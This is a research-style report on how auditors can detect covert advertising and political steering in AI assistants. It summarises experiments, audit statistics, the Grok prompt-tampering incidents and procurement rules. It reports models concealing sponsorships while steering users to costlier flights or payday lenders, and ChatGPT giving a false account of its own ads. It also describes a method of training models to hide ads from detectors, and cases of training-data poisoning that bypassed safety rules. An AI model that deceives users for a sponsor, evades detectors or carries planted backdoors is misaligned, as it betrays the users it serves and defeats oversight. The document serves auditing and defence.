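OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. By October, its ad programme had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) explains that ads may appear on the Free and Go plans but not on the more expensive ones. When OpenAI announced the test, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would "not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you" (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*).

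*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects the main companies' official positions as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Advertising or shopping features | What the company states |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads below answers on the Free and Go plans | Ads carry labels and do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers | A short text explains how each ad relates to the conversation |
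| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | Ads come from Google's existing auctions |
| Meta AI | Shopping help; Meta may use conversations to choose ads on its other services | No disclosure of paid placement in answers |
| Perplexity | Product listings and direct purchases | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | Advertisers have no influence on answers |

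Google's Gemini app is separate from AI Overviews. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that Google had no plans for ads in Gemini, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented service that lets advertisers bid to insert content into the generated text itself, so no company admits to anything like Camargo's probability placement.

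Outsiders can study the labelled ads because they are visible. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, found ads on about 26% of the 50,006 commercial prompts it collected in July 2026. Checking that the answers are independent of the ads is much harder. OpenAI says that one system selects ads and another writes the reply, but outsiders can't inspect either. Asking ChatGPT doesn't help, because its answers about its own ads can be false. In AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, a reporter who had seen no ads asked why, and ChatGPT answered that they appeared only on mobile devices, which OpenAI said was untrue.

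Advertising rules can also change after launch. OpenAI's original announcement ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics". In April 2026, the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, although it still excluded sensitive conversations. OpenAI had not corrected the announcement by August, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Its promise about the answers was still in place at the end of August.

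### When the operator's prompt names a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when their operator has something to sell. The researchers gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant and offered each a choice of two flights, one nearly twice the price of the other. The system prompt suggested but did not require that the model prioritise certain sponsoring airlines, including the one with the expensive flight. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that any existing preference for an airline would average out.

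Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Rewording the suggestion made no significant difference.

In another experiment, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so checking the facts in the answers would not have exposed the promotion. But when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time.

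This suggests that one line in a booking site's prompt would often be enough to steer the model, and that a customer can't count on the model to object to the instruction or disclose it. It isn't evidence that a real booking site has written such a prompt.

### Asking for a comparison table

In *Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated these experiments with ten open-weight models and two of the original OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They found a somewhat weaker effect. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average and the OpenAI models 53.0%, but only three of the twelve models exceeded 50%. They reproduced the difference between customers, with all ten open-weight models recommending the expensive flight more often to those who seemed wealthier. They also reproduced a more worrying result from the original study.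 When payday lenders were the sponsors and the user described money troubles, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials.

Maier and colleagues then tried four short additions to the user's message in the flight experiment. The most effective was a request to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero in the OpenAI models.

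The request also told the model to choose by price, although the paper's title attributes the result to the table. Telling the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, reduced the rate to 2.4% in the open-weight models and 6.5% in the OpenAI ones. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the open-weight models at 20.1%. Stating a clear criterion probably accounted for most of the reduction. A shop owner could likewise list the required features and a maximum price before asking for a recommendation.

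This defence may not work against steering applied outside the prompt. When the operator's suggestion is in the prompt, the model weighs it against the user's request. A logit policy acts after the model has processed both, so it can still raise the chance of vendor A's name appearing in the table and in the final choice. A steering vector or a preference trained into the weights could also change how the model fills in the table. Maier and colleagues tested none of these. They also put both flights and their prices in the prompt, whereas an assistant asked about accounting software has to choose which packages to list. Even an operator who used only a prompt could write a firmer one, with instructions for handling a customer's request for a table.

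### Swapping the brand names

To test whether a brand's name affects a model's recommendation, an auditor can describe two similar accounting packages, call one A and the other B, and ask which a small shop should buy. The auditor then asks again with the names swapped and everything else unchanged. The auditor also randomises which package comes first, because models can favour an option for its position.

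Suppose the assistant prefers the first description 70% of the time, whatever name it carries. Vendor A has that description in half of the questions and the other description in the rest, so the assistant picks A in

$$0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.50$$

of its answers. An assistant that ignores the names should therefore pick A half the time, and the auditor doesn't need a reference model to know this. If it picks A 60% of the time, the name itself is having an effect. The two descriptions should be close in quality, since a modest push toward A would rarely change the answer if one package were obviously better.

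Mirrored questions don't show which packages the assistant would suggest unprompted. To find out, the auditor has to ask an open question and compare the answers with a baseline. The best baseline is a trusted copy of the model, but none is available for a closed model. A rival assistant is a poor substitute because it may be drawing on different web pages. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of 1,536 answers to product questions, found that ChatGPT and Gemini shared an average of only 5.4% of their displayed source domains when answering the same question.

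The developer's own API isn't a reliable baseline either. In the same audit, the API and the consumer app shared only 12.0% of domains for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. An auditor who wants to know what ordinary customers see has to test the app.

OpenAI's advertising may offer a better comparison. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, free users could turn them off by accepting fewer daily messages, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users*. If that option is still available, an auditor could put the same questions to free accounts with and without ads. Different recommendations would be evidence against OpenAI's promise, but the comparison would miss any steering that affected both groups.

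The auditor should use fresh accounts and start a new conversation for each question, so that earlier chats don't affect the answers. Some accounts should also have an invented history, such as that of a prosperous business. Wu and colleagues found that a model may treat such customers differently, and an operator could deliberately target them.

The questions also need varied wording. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request, so a single answer is very weak evidence of what an assistant usually recommends.

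Before collecting any answers, the auditor should write down the questions, the brand under suspicion, the number of answers, the statistical test and what counts as a recommendation. The definition of a recommendation can change the result substantially. Maier and colleagues had three different models label the same answers from the flight experiment, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on the labeller. An early version of their software gave a labelling model too little space to finish, which produced a rate of 4.7%. A person should therefore check a sample of the labels without knowing which system wrote each answer.

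### How many answers to collect

Suppose the baseline recommends vendor A in 50% of answers and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 60%. With a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, the number of answers needed from each system is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the false positive rate and the 0.84 from the power. With $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.6$, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384. A more exact formula gives 388, so the auditor needs about 390 answers from each system. Detecting a rise to only 55% would take nearly 1,600 from each. A mirrored test needs fewer, about 195 answers in total, because the auditor already knows that the rate would be 50% without steering.

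If the baseline recommends A in 195 of 390 answers and the suspected service does so in 234, the difference is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is about 3.6 points. The difference is 2.8 times its standard error, and one at least this large would happen by chance in about one of every 200 audits.

These figures are based on every answer being independent, but answers to the same question tend to be alike. If the auditor asks each question ten times and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.1, the required number of answers can rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Writing more questions is usually better than repeating a few.

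An auditor with no particular brand in mind might test 50 at once. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false positive rate, an honest assistant has about a 92% chance ($1 - 0.95^{50}$) of failing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 50 and test each brand at a 0.1% false positive rate. This raises the number of answers needed for the 50% and 60% example from about 390 to about 840. Alternatively, the auditor can use the first round only to pick out suspicious brands, then test those few on new answers.

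### Products the assistant leaves out

An omission of vendor B is harder to notice than praise for vendor A, because a shop owner who has never heard of B won't know it is missing. Qiu and Mei point out that users can't easily detect or contest an omission, and that finding one requires comparing the answer with what the system would have written without the influence. Looking for criticism of B may not help. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search, found no unfavourable mentions of any brand in the answers its researchers inspected.

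The auditor can count how often the answers mention each vendor. If a trusted copy mentions B in 25% of its answers, the chance that twelve answers in a row would omit B is $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%. If B never appears, the auditor can ask the model about it by name. An accurate description would rule out a lack of information about B as the cause, though there might still be a good reason not to recommend it.

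*A new test for if your LLM is subtly manipulating you*, a blog post from December 2025, proposes a way to bring out what a model is suppressing. It uses contrastive decoding, a method that generates text by comparing two models' probabilities. The auditor looks for answers that a trusted model finds likely but the suspected one doesn't:

$$D = \log P_{\text{trusted}} - \log P_{\text{suspect}}$$

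If the trusted model gives vendor B a probability of 0.30 and the suspected model gives it 0.02, $D$ is about 2.7. If the trusted model gives vendor A 0.30 and the suspected model gives it 0.60, $D$ is about −0.7. Text chosen for high values of $D$ will therefore tend to recommend B.

To test this, the blogger trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer programming questions with JAX, a machine-learning framework, and never with its competitor PyTorch. The trained model used no PyTorch in its answers to 50 new questions. The blogger then contrasted it with an ordinary Mistral 7B model, and the resulting text used PyTorch 2.85 times as often as Mistral did alone.

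The test needs log probabilities for the most likely tokens, which many services don't supply, and a second model that the auditor trusts. It is also slow, and the auditor must already have a question that triggers the suppression. Contrastive decoding exaggerates any difference between two models, including innocent ones. The post doesn't give results for contrasting Mistral with an unaltered Qwen, so part of the increase might have nothing to do with the suppression. The method is better for generating suspicions than for confirming them. An auditor could then count how often the service mentions the products that the test brings up.

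### Recognising an advertisement inside an answer

People are not good at spotting ads in a chatbot's answers. In experiments reviewed by Qiu and Mei, users often failed to notice them, and answers with ads could seem as helpful as answers without them, or more so. A drop in quality is also unlikely to reveal the ads. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to include ads lowered its scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

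Software can do much better if the ads resemble those it was trained on. In 2025, the academic competition Touché asked teams to write answers with hidden ads and to detect such answers. Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *IU-NLP at Touché*, report that their detectors reached F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of ads that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

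The same team also trained a model to hide ads. Another model scored several drafts of each answer by how noticeable the ad was, and the training rewarded the subtler ones. The competition's standard detector found only 71% of the resulting ads. An operator could train a model the same way against any detector it could run.

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if hidden ads are rare. Suppose it finds 99% of ads and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers. If 10 of 10,000 answers contain an ad, it will flag about 10 real ads and 100 ordinary answers. A detector that checks answers one at a time also cannot catch a policy that raises recommendations of vendor A from 30% to 46%, because an unsteered model could have written any of those answers. Detecting that change requires counting recommendations across many answers.

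### Preferences nobody paid for

An audit may find that an assistant prefers vendor A even though nobody arranged it. Models learn from text in which some brands appear far more often than others, and with more praise. To isolate this effect, *The Popular Get More Popular* controlled the web page that each model read before answering, and still found a bias toward well-known brands. Telling the model about the customer weakened the bias with all three customer profiles tested, and significantly with two of them.

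Vendors can also influence an assistant's recommendations by manipulating search results without the operator's knowledge. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) describes a benchmark for measuring this. It uses 1,000 informational articles, each with one sentence replaced by a version that mentions a chosen brand, and tracks whether an AI search engine retrieves the altered article and repeats the brand in its answer. Where the service allows it, an auditor can check for this influence by asking the same questions with web search turned off. If the preference for A disappears, it probably came from the pages that the assistant read.

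Qiu and Mei distinguish paid advertising, a platform's promotion of its own products, and manipulation by outsiders. All three can produce the same answers, but they call for different remedies, respectively disclosure, competition law and better security. An assistant may also favor a product because it is better. To check this, *The Popular Get More Popular* suggests comparing recommendations with an independent list of products matched for price and specification. If two packages have the same price and features but the assistant recommends one three times as often as the other, quality is a less convincing explanation.

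### What the law requires

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Wu and colleagues note that the commission applies this to rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments, and they argue that a chatbot that conceals a sponsorship could break the same rule. The commission's Endorsement Guides also call for clear disclosure of any connection between an endorser and the seller that people wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. The guides were written for human endorsers and organisations, so how they apply to a chatbot's own words is less certain.

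The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires traders who show search results to clearly disclose any paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. Its definition of ranking doesn't depend on the technology used, so it could plausibly cover a chatbot's list of products. However, the directive protects only consumers, so it doesn't protect a shop owner who buys accounting software for the business. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and identify who paid for them, but whether a particular chatbot counts as an online platform depends on how it works.

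These rules depend on facts that an audit of answers can't establish, such as whether vendor A paid and what the operator did in return. A regulator can demand the contracts, system prompts and serving code, and a well-documented audit could give it a reason to.

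## Testing for political and ideological steering

Tests for political steering rarely have a clear expected result, because people disagree about what a fair answer would be. In a product test, by contrast, swapping two brand names shouldn't change which accounting package an assistant recommends. An auditor can still check whether a service's answers to political questions have suddenly changed, or whether it treats opposing sides differently, but whether either finding counts as bias depends on the standard the auditor chooses.

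### What happened to Grok

The best-documented cases involve Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorized change and gave the same explanation for another incident three months later, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

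The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to an xAI statement reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Someone edited the system prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X. For several hours the bot made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the question was unrelated to the country. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed the problem themselves.

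xAI said that the edit told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies, in a statement quoted by IT-Online. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to watch for incidents around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. However, it never released the altered prompt itself, as Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, point out.

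In July, Grok also posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the model, which for 16 hours had made Grok likely to echo extremist posts by users of X. The day after Grok's posts appeared, xAI launched Grok 4, and users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this with a question about Israel and the Palestinians, but found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to consult Musk. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for those of its maker. The company then changed the prompt.

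The May edit was easy to notice because it affected unrelated conversations. If it had changed only answers to questions about South Africa, users might have assumed those answers were normal for Grok.

### What a published prompt can show

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders look for slanted instructions and track changes, but it doesn't prove that the service uses that prompt. The prompt on GitHub and the one on xAI's servers are separate copies, so an employee who can edit the server copy without review can leave the GitHub copy unchanged. An operator could also publish one prompt and send another to certain users. Even an accurate copy wouldn't reveal a steering vector or a logit policy, and nobody could have predicted from Grok 4's prompt that the model would look up Musk's opinions.

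An auditor can partly test whether a consumer app uses its published prompt if the developer sells access to the same model through an API. The auditor sends the published prompt through the API, asks a set of political questions, and compares the answers with those from the app. A large difference would justify asking the developer for an explanation, but it wouldn't prove that the published prompt is false, because the app may also use web search or different settings. Stronger evidence has to come from the machine that runs the model, and a later section describes hardware that can attest to the prompt it loaded.

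### Censorship in downloaded models

Running one's own copy of a model removes the host's prompt and filters, but not a slant in the weights. China, for example, requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users saw the company's app begin to display answers on forbidden subjects and then delete them. A filter in the app can do that, and people who downloaded the weights didn't have the filter.

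The downloaded model still avoided many of the same subjects. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions about topics censored in China. Perplexity started from the public weights, so the evasive answers it set out to remove couldn't have come from DeepSeek's app. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The US government has an interest in that result, so the comparison would be worth repeating elsewhere.

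An auditor can find the source of this kind of censorship by asking the app and a downloaded copy of the model the same question. If only the app refuses, the cause is probably something in the service. If both refuse, the cause is probably in the weights, and the host would pass a model equality test.

### Neutral compared with what?

Suppose the shop owner asks an assistant in many conversations whether the minimum wage should rise, and its answers favour a rise in 60% of them. That figure alone doesn't show bias. The table uses invented results to compare it with four baselines.

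| Baseline | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| An unsteered reference model | The copy also favours a rise in 60% of answers | The host has added no slant |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Asked for the best case on each side, the assistant writes 400 words for a rise and 150 against | It leans toward a rise |
| Other companies' models | They favour a rise in 75% of answers | It leans against a rise |
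| Public opinion | Half the public favours a rise | It leans toward a rise |

All four results could be accurate, because each was measured against a different baseline. Comparison with the reference model is the right way to find covert steering by a host, but it can't show whether the original model was fair. Mirrored requests also work for closed models, but the auditor has to decide which requests are true opposites, and equal treatment can be wrong when the evidence strongly favours one side. For example, an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism shouldn't be as confident as one arguing that they don't.

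Other companies' models are an imperfect baseline because developers train on much of the same text, so the models may share a slant. Public opinion is also imperfect, since it varies between countries and changes over time, and a majority can be mistaken about a fact. An auditor should therefore name the baseline before collecting any answers, to avoid picking whichever one supports the suspicion.

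Some researchers doubt that any baseline could define a completely neutral assistant. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that neutrality is subjective, and that bias enters through the training data, the system's design and how people use it. A model can't discuss a political dispute without putting some facts first and using some name for each side. A model that refused to discuss politics would withhold information that some users need more than others.

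Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose ways for developers to approximate it, such as presenting several reasonable views or telling users which way an answer leans. They also consider offering people a choice of models with different outlooks. But an assistant that lists every view may be little help to someone who wants a judgment, and a choice of models helps only if users know how each one leans.

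Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) raises the problem that the more features a test requires to be equal, the fewer models will pass. If both answers in a pair had to use "although" within their first ten words, almost no model would pass. But a test that compared only the answers' length would miss loaded language.

### Testing opposing requests

Anthropic's evaluation consists of 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay arguing for a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an essay arguing for a Republican one. Some prompts ask for stories or jokes, where a slant may be less obvious than in an argument.

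A grading model reads both answers and judges whether they are equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. It separately records whether each answer mentions opposing views and whether the tested model refused. Anthropic ran the test on six models, with its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal.

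Anthropic didn't test all the models under the same conditions. It gave its own models the Claude.ai system prompt, which it had recently updated with instructions to be even-handed. It also gave Grok and Llama their system prompts, but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none. Anthropic found that a system prompt can noticeably change the result, so the 5-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may not reflect a difference between the models that customers use.

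Another concern is that a Claude model graded other Claude models. Anthropic repeated part of the evaluation with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs for even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. Their scores for the six models had a correlation of 0.86. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. High agreement doesn't rule out a bias that both graders share.

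Outsiders can repeat this evaluation because Anthropic released the prompts, grader instructions and code. Businesses that build products on Claude through the API may configure it to express their own views, so an auditor would have to run the prompts on the finished product to learn how it behaves. The published test covers mainly US politics and only the first answer in a conversation, so it could miss a slant that appears when a user asks a follow-up question.

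### Bias in tone and framing

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, looked for less visible differences. In one example, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and Islam. The model produced a long list of harms caused by Christianity. For Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack" and offered a shorter criticism of particular laws and movements. Each answer might seem reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

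One test pairs subjects with similar roles on the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and prompts the model to argue for and against each. A judging model scores sentiment consistency by comparing the two answers using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques, including selective caveats and demands for stronger proof from one side. It also rates how helpful each answer is, and the average is the score for helpfulness consistency.

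| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

These scores are far below those in Anthropic's evaluation, but that doesn't mean that models became less fair between 2025 and 2026. The sentiment judge penalises small differences in framing that Anthropic's grader might ignore. The second measure's name is also misleading, because it averages the helpfulness of separate answers. A model that was half as helpful as possible to both sides would score about 50% despite treating them identically, so a low score can mean that a model is cautious about politics in general.

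Two measures are still better than one for spotting evasion. A model can look balanced by hedging everything, or look helpful by adopting whatever slant the user requests. Phan and colleagues used both scores to train an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 500 prompts for each. For the prompts about framing, the training reward was a product:

$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{helpfulness}}$$

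The model gets no reward for a refusal, even a perfectly balanced one, because a refusal's helpfulness is zero. A helpful answer gets a higher reward the closer its framing is to the midpoint between a left-leaning example and a right-leaning one. After training, the model's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of any commercial model in the comparison.

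Some of that improvement could come from the model learning what this kind of judge scores highly. The researchers guarded against this by training with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and testing with GPT-5.5. They also ran a different kind of test, which infers how much a model values the lives of people from different groups. The trained model's valuations were closer to equal across race, religion and political orientation, but still not equal.

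The work also suggests that a developer could easily train a model to favor one side. The researchers set the reward to be highest at the midpoint. A developer who moved that peak toward one of the examples would presumably get a model that leans that way but remains helpful, and its system prompt would not reveal the lean.

### OpenAI's own evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 scores the answers from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's anger.

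This is a different standard from equal treatment. A model that enthusiastically agreed with angry users on both sides could do well in a test of mirrored requests, but OpenAI would count both answers as biased. OpenAI based its standard on its own written rules for how its models should behave, and even the sample answers it used to illustrate those rules don't get a perfect score.

The two older models, GPT-4o and o3, had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions biased their answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

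OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI doesn't give the share of political answers, so readers can't work out how often someone who asks about politics gets a biased reply.

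Outsiders also cannot repeat the test exactly, because OpenAI published only a handful of sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions. They could write a similar test, but a different score might be due to the questions instead of the model. The evaluation leaves out answers that use web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

### Detecting a sudden change

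Kröger and Barkett, two researchers at Columbia University, avoid defining neutrality by comparing a service with its own past. The auditor asks a few open-ended political questions many times and stores the answers, then asks the same questions again later. As in Stability Monitor, software turns each answer into a list of numbers. It then averages the lists in each batch and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages:

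$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\|\mu_1\|\,\|\mu_2\|}$$

A value of 1 means the averages point in the same direction. If the old average were (0.8, 0.6) and the new one (0.6, 0.8), the similarity would be 0.96. Shuffling the old and new answers to each question, as in the MMD test, shows whether the similarity is lower than chance would explain. The researchers accepted a 5% false positive rate.

The researchers tested this by adding slanted instructions to the system prompts of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In some prompts, they told the model to be a believer in a particular religion. In others, they told it to be a believer in a conspiracy theory and to let that belief influence its answers without mentioning it. The auditor asked about politics in general and never about the conspiracy theory. In the last experiment, the researchers added a conservative Christian slant to Grok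 4's long published prompt.

Across all experiments, the method flagged 444 of the 454 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and wrongly flagged 5 of the 196 in which it hadn't. The Grok result is narrower than the others because all 37 detections involved the same altered prompt. An audit needs only five questions, and the researchers said they would release their code and data, so outsiders should be able to repeat it on any service that returns text.

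An alarm doesn't show that the answers have become more biased. Earlier work found that the same statistical test can react even to spelling mistakes in a system prompt, and an update that made a model fairer would also set it off. Someone still has to read the answers, or run mirrored requests before and after the change. Like other monitoring, the method misses a slant that predates the first batch. Kröger and Barkett didn't test it on fine-tuning or altered search results.

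For a known concern, such as the minimum wage, the auditor can also record how often the service takes each side and use the sample-size formula from the previous section. These counts would show which way the answers moved.

### Can a slanted assistant change minds?

Experiments suggest that an AI writing assistant with slanted suggestions can shift its users' opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants, who wrote about social issues while an AI assistant suggested ways to finish their sentences. When the researchers slanted the suggestions toward one side, participants' opinions in a later survey moved the same way. Most participants didn't notice the slant, and warning them about it before or after they wrote didn't prevent the effect. Writing with the suggestions also influenced people more than reading similar arguments as ordinary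 text.

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, had 935 registered US voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three language models. Although the researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, the Democratic candidate's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The models' leanings came from their training, not from an operator, so a service could pass every identity and integrity check and still have this effect.

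Neither study measured the effect of slightly biasing a model's logits. Both measured opinions soon after people used the models, so any change may have faded later. But an operator with millions of users could affect a close vote by changing the minds of a small fraction of them.

### US government purchasing rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the models the US government buys. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of the dogmas that models must not promote. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order may therefore permit an openly declared slant while forbidding the same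 slant in secret.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, lists what agencies should request from vendors. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its training data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can request system prompts, details of content filters, and the methods and results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with foreign regulations. A reseller may have to disclose any prompts, filters or fine-tuning it added to someone else's model.

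These are useful questions for any large customer. But OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, and nothing on its list would confirm that the disclosed prompt is the one in use. The government would mostly rely on the vendor's word and the threat of ending the contract.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Agencies have applied it in different ways. Under the contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), contractors must test for political bias, with paired prompts where feasible, describe system prompts on request, and give notice before making changes likely to affect neutrality. The department can withhold payment if a contractor doesn't fix a violation.

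The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, by contrast loosened its proposed rules. Its March 2026 draft would have banned "partisan or ideological judgments" (Mondaq, 2026, *AI For Government*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a later draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version, which took effect on 19 October, drops the ban and requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. But the government can still run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

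The GSA's clause is an interim policy. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October, with templates its buyers can adapt to each contract. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) quotes the official responsible as saying that compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory.

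Critics mostly object to how much discretion the rules give officials. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that the government could label content it dislikes "ideological" and refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final GSA clause much less harmful than the drafts but thinks an administration could still use its broad wording to advance a political agenda. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and said they show how unworkable the original requirement was. All three comments appear in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

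A vendor has a reason to satisfy whichever administration is in office, and a model adjusted to please one administration could look biased to the next. Publishing the test questions, the grading rules and the baseline would at least let outsiders see which standard the government had applied.

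## Looking for hidden objectives trained into the weights

If a developer trained a model to prefer vendor A, the model would pass every identity check described so far, because the auditor's reference copy would have the same preference. If the developer also trained the model to conceal the preference, it would have a hidden objective, and an auditor would have to investigate the model itself to find it.

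A hidden objective may come from someone other than the developer, because models learn from text on the public web and outsiders can plant text there. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a security researcher who put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users bypass the model's safety rules. The report also cites a study by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to tamper with models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models train on more text, which makes those documents harder to find.

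### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

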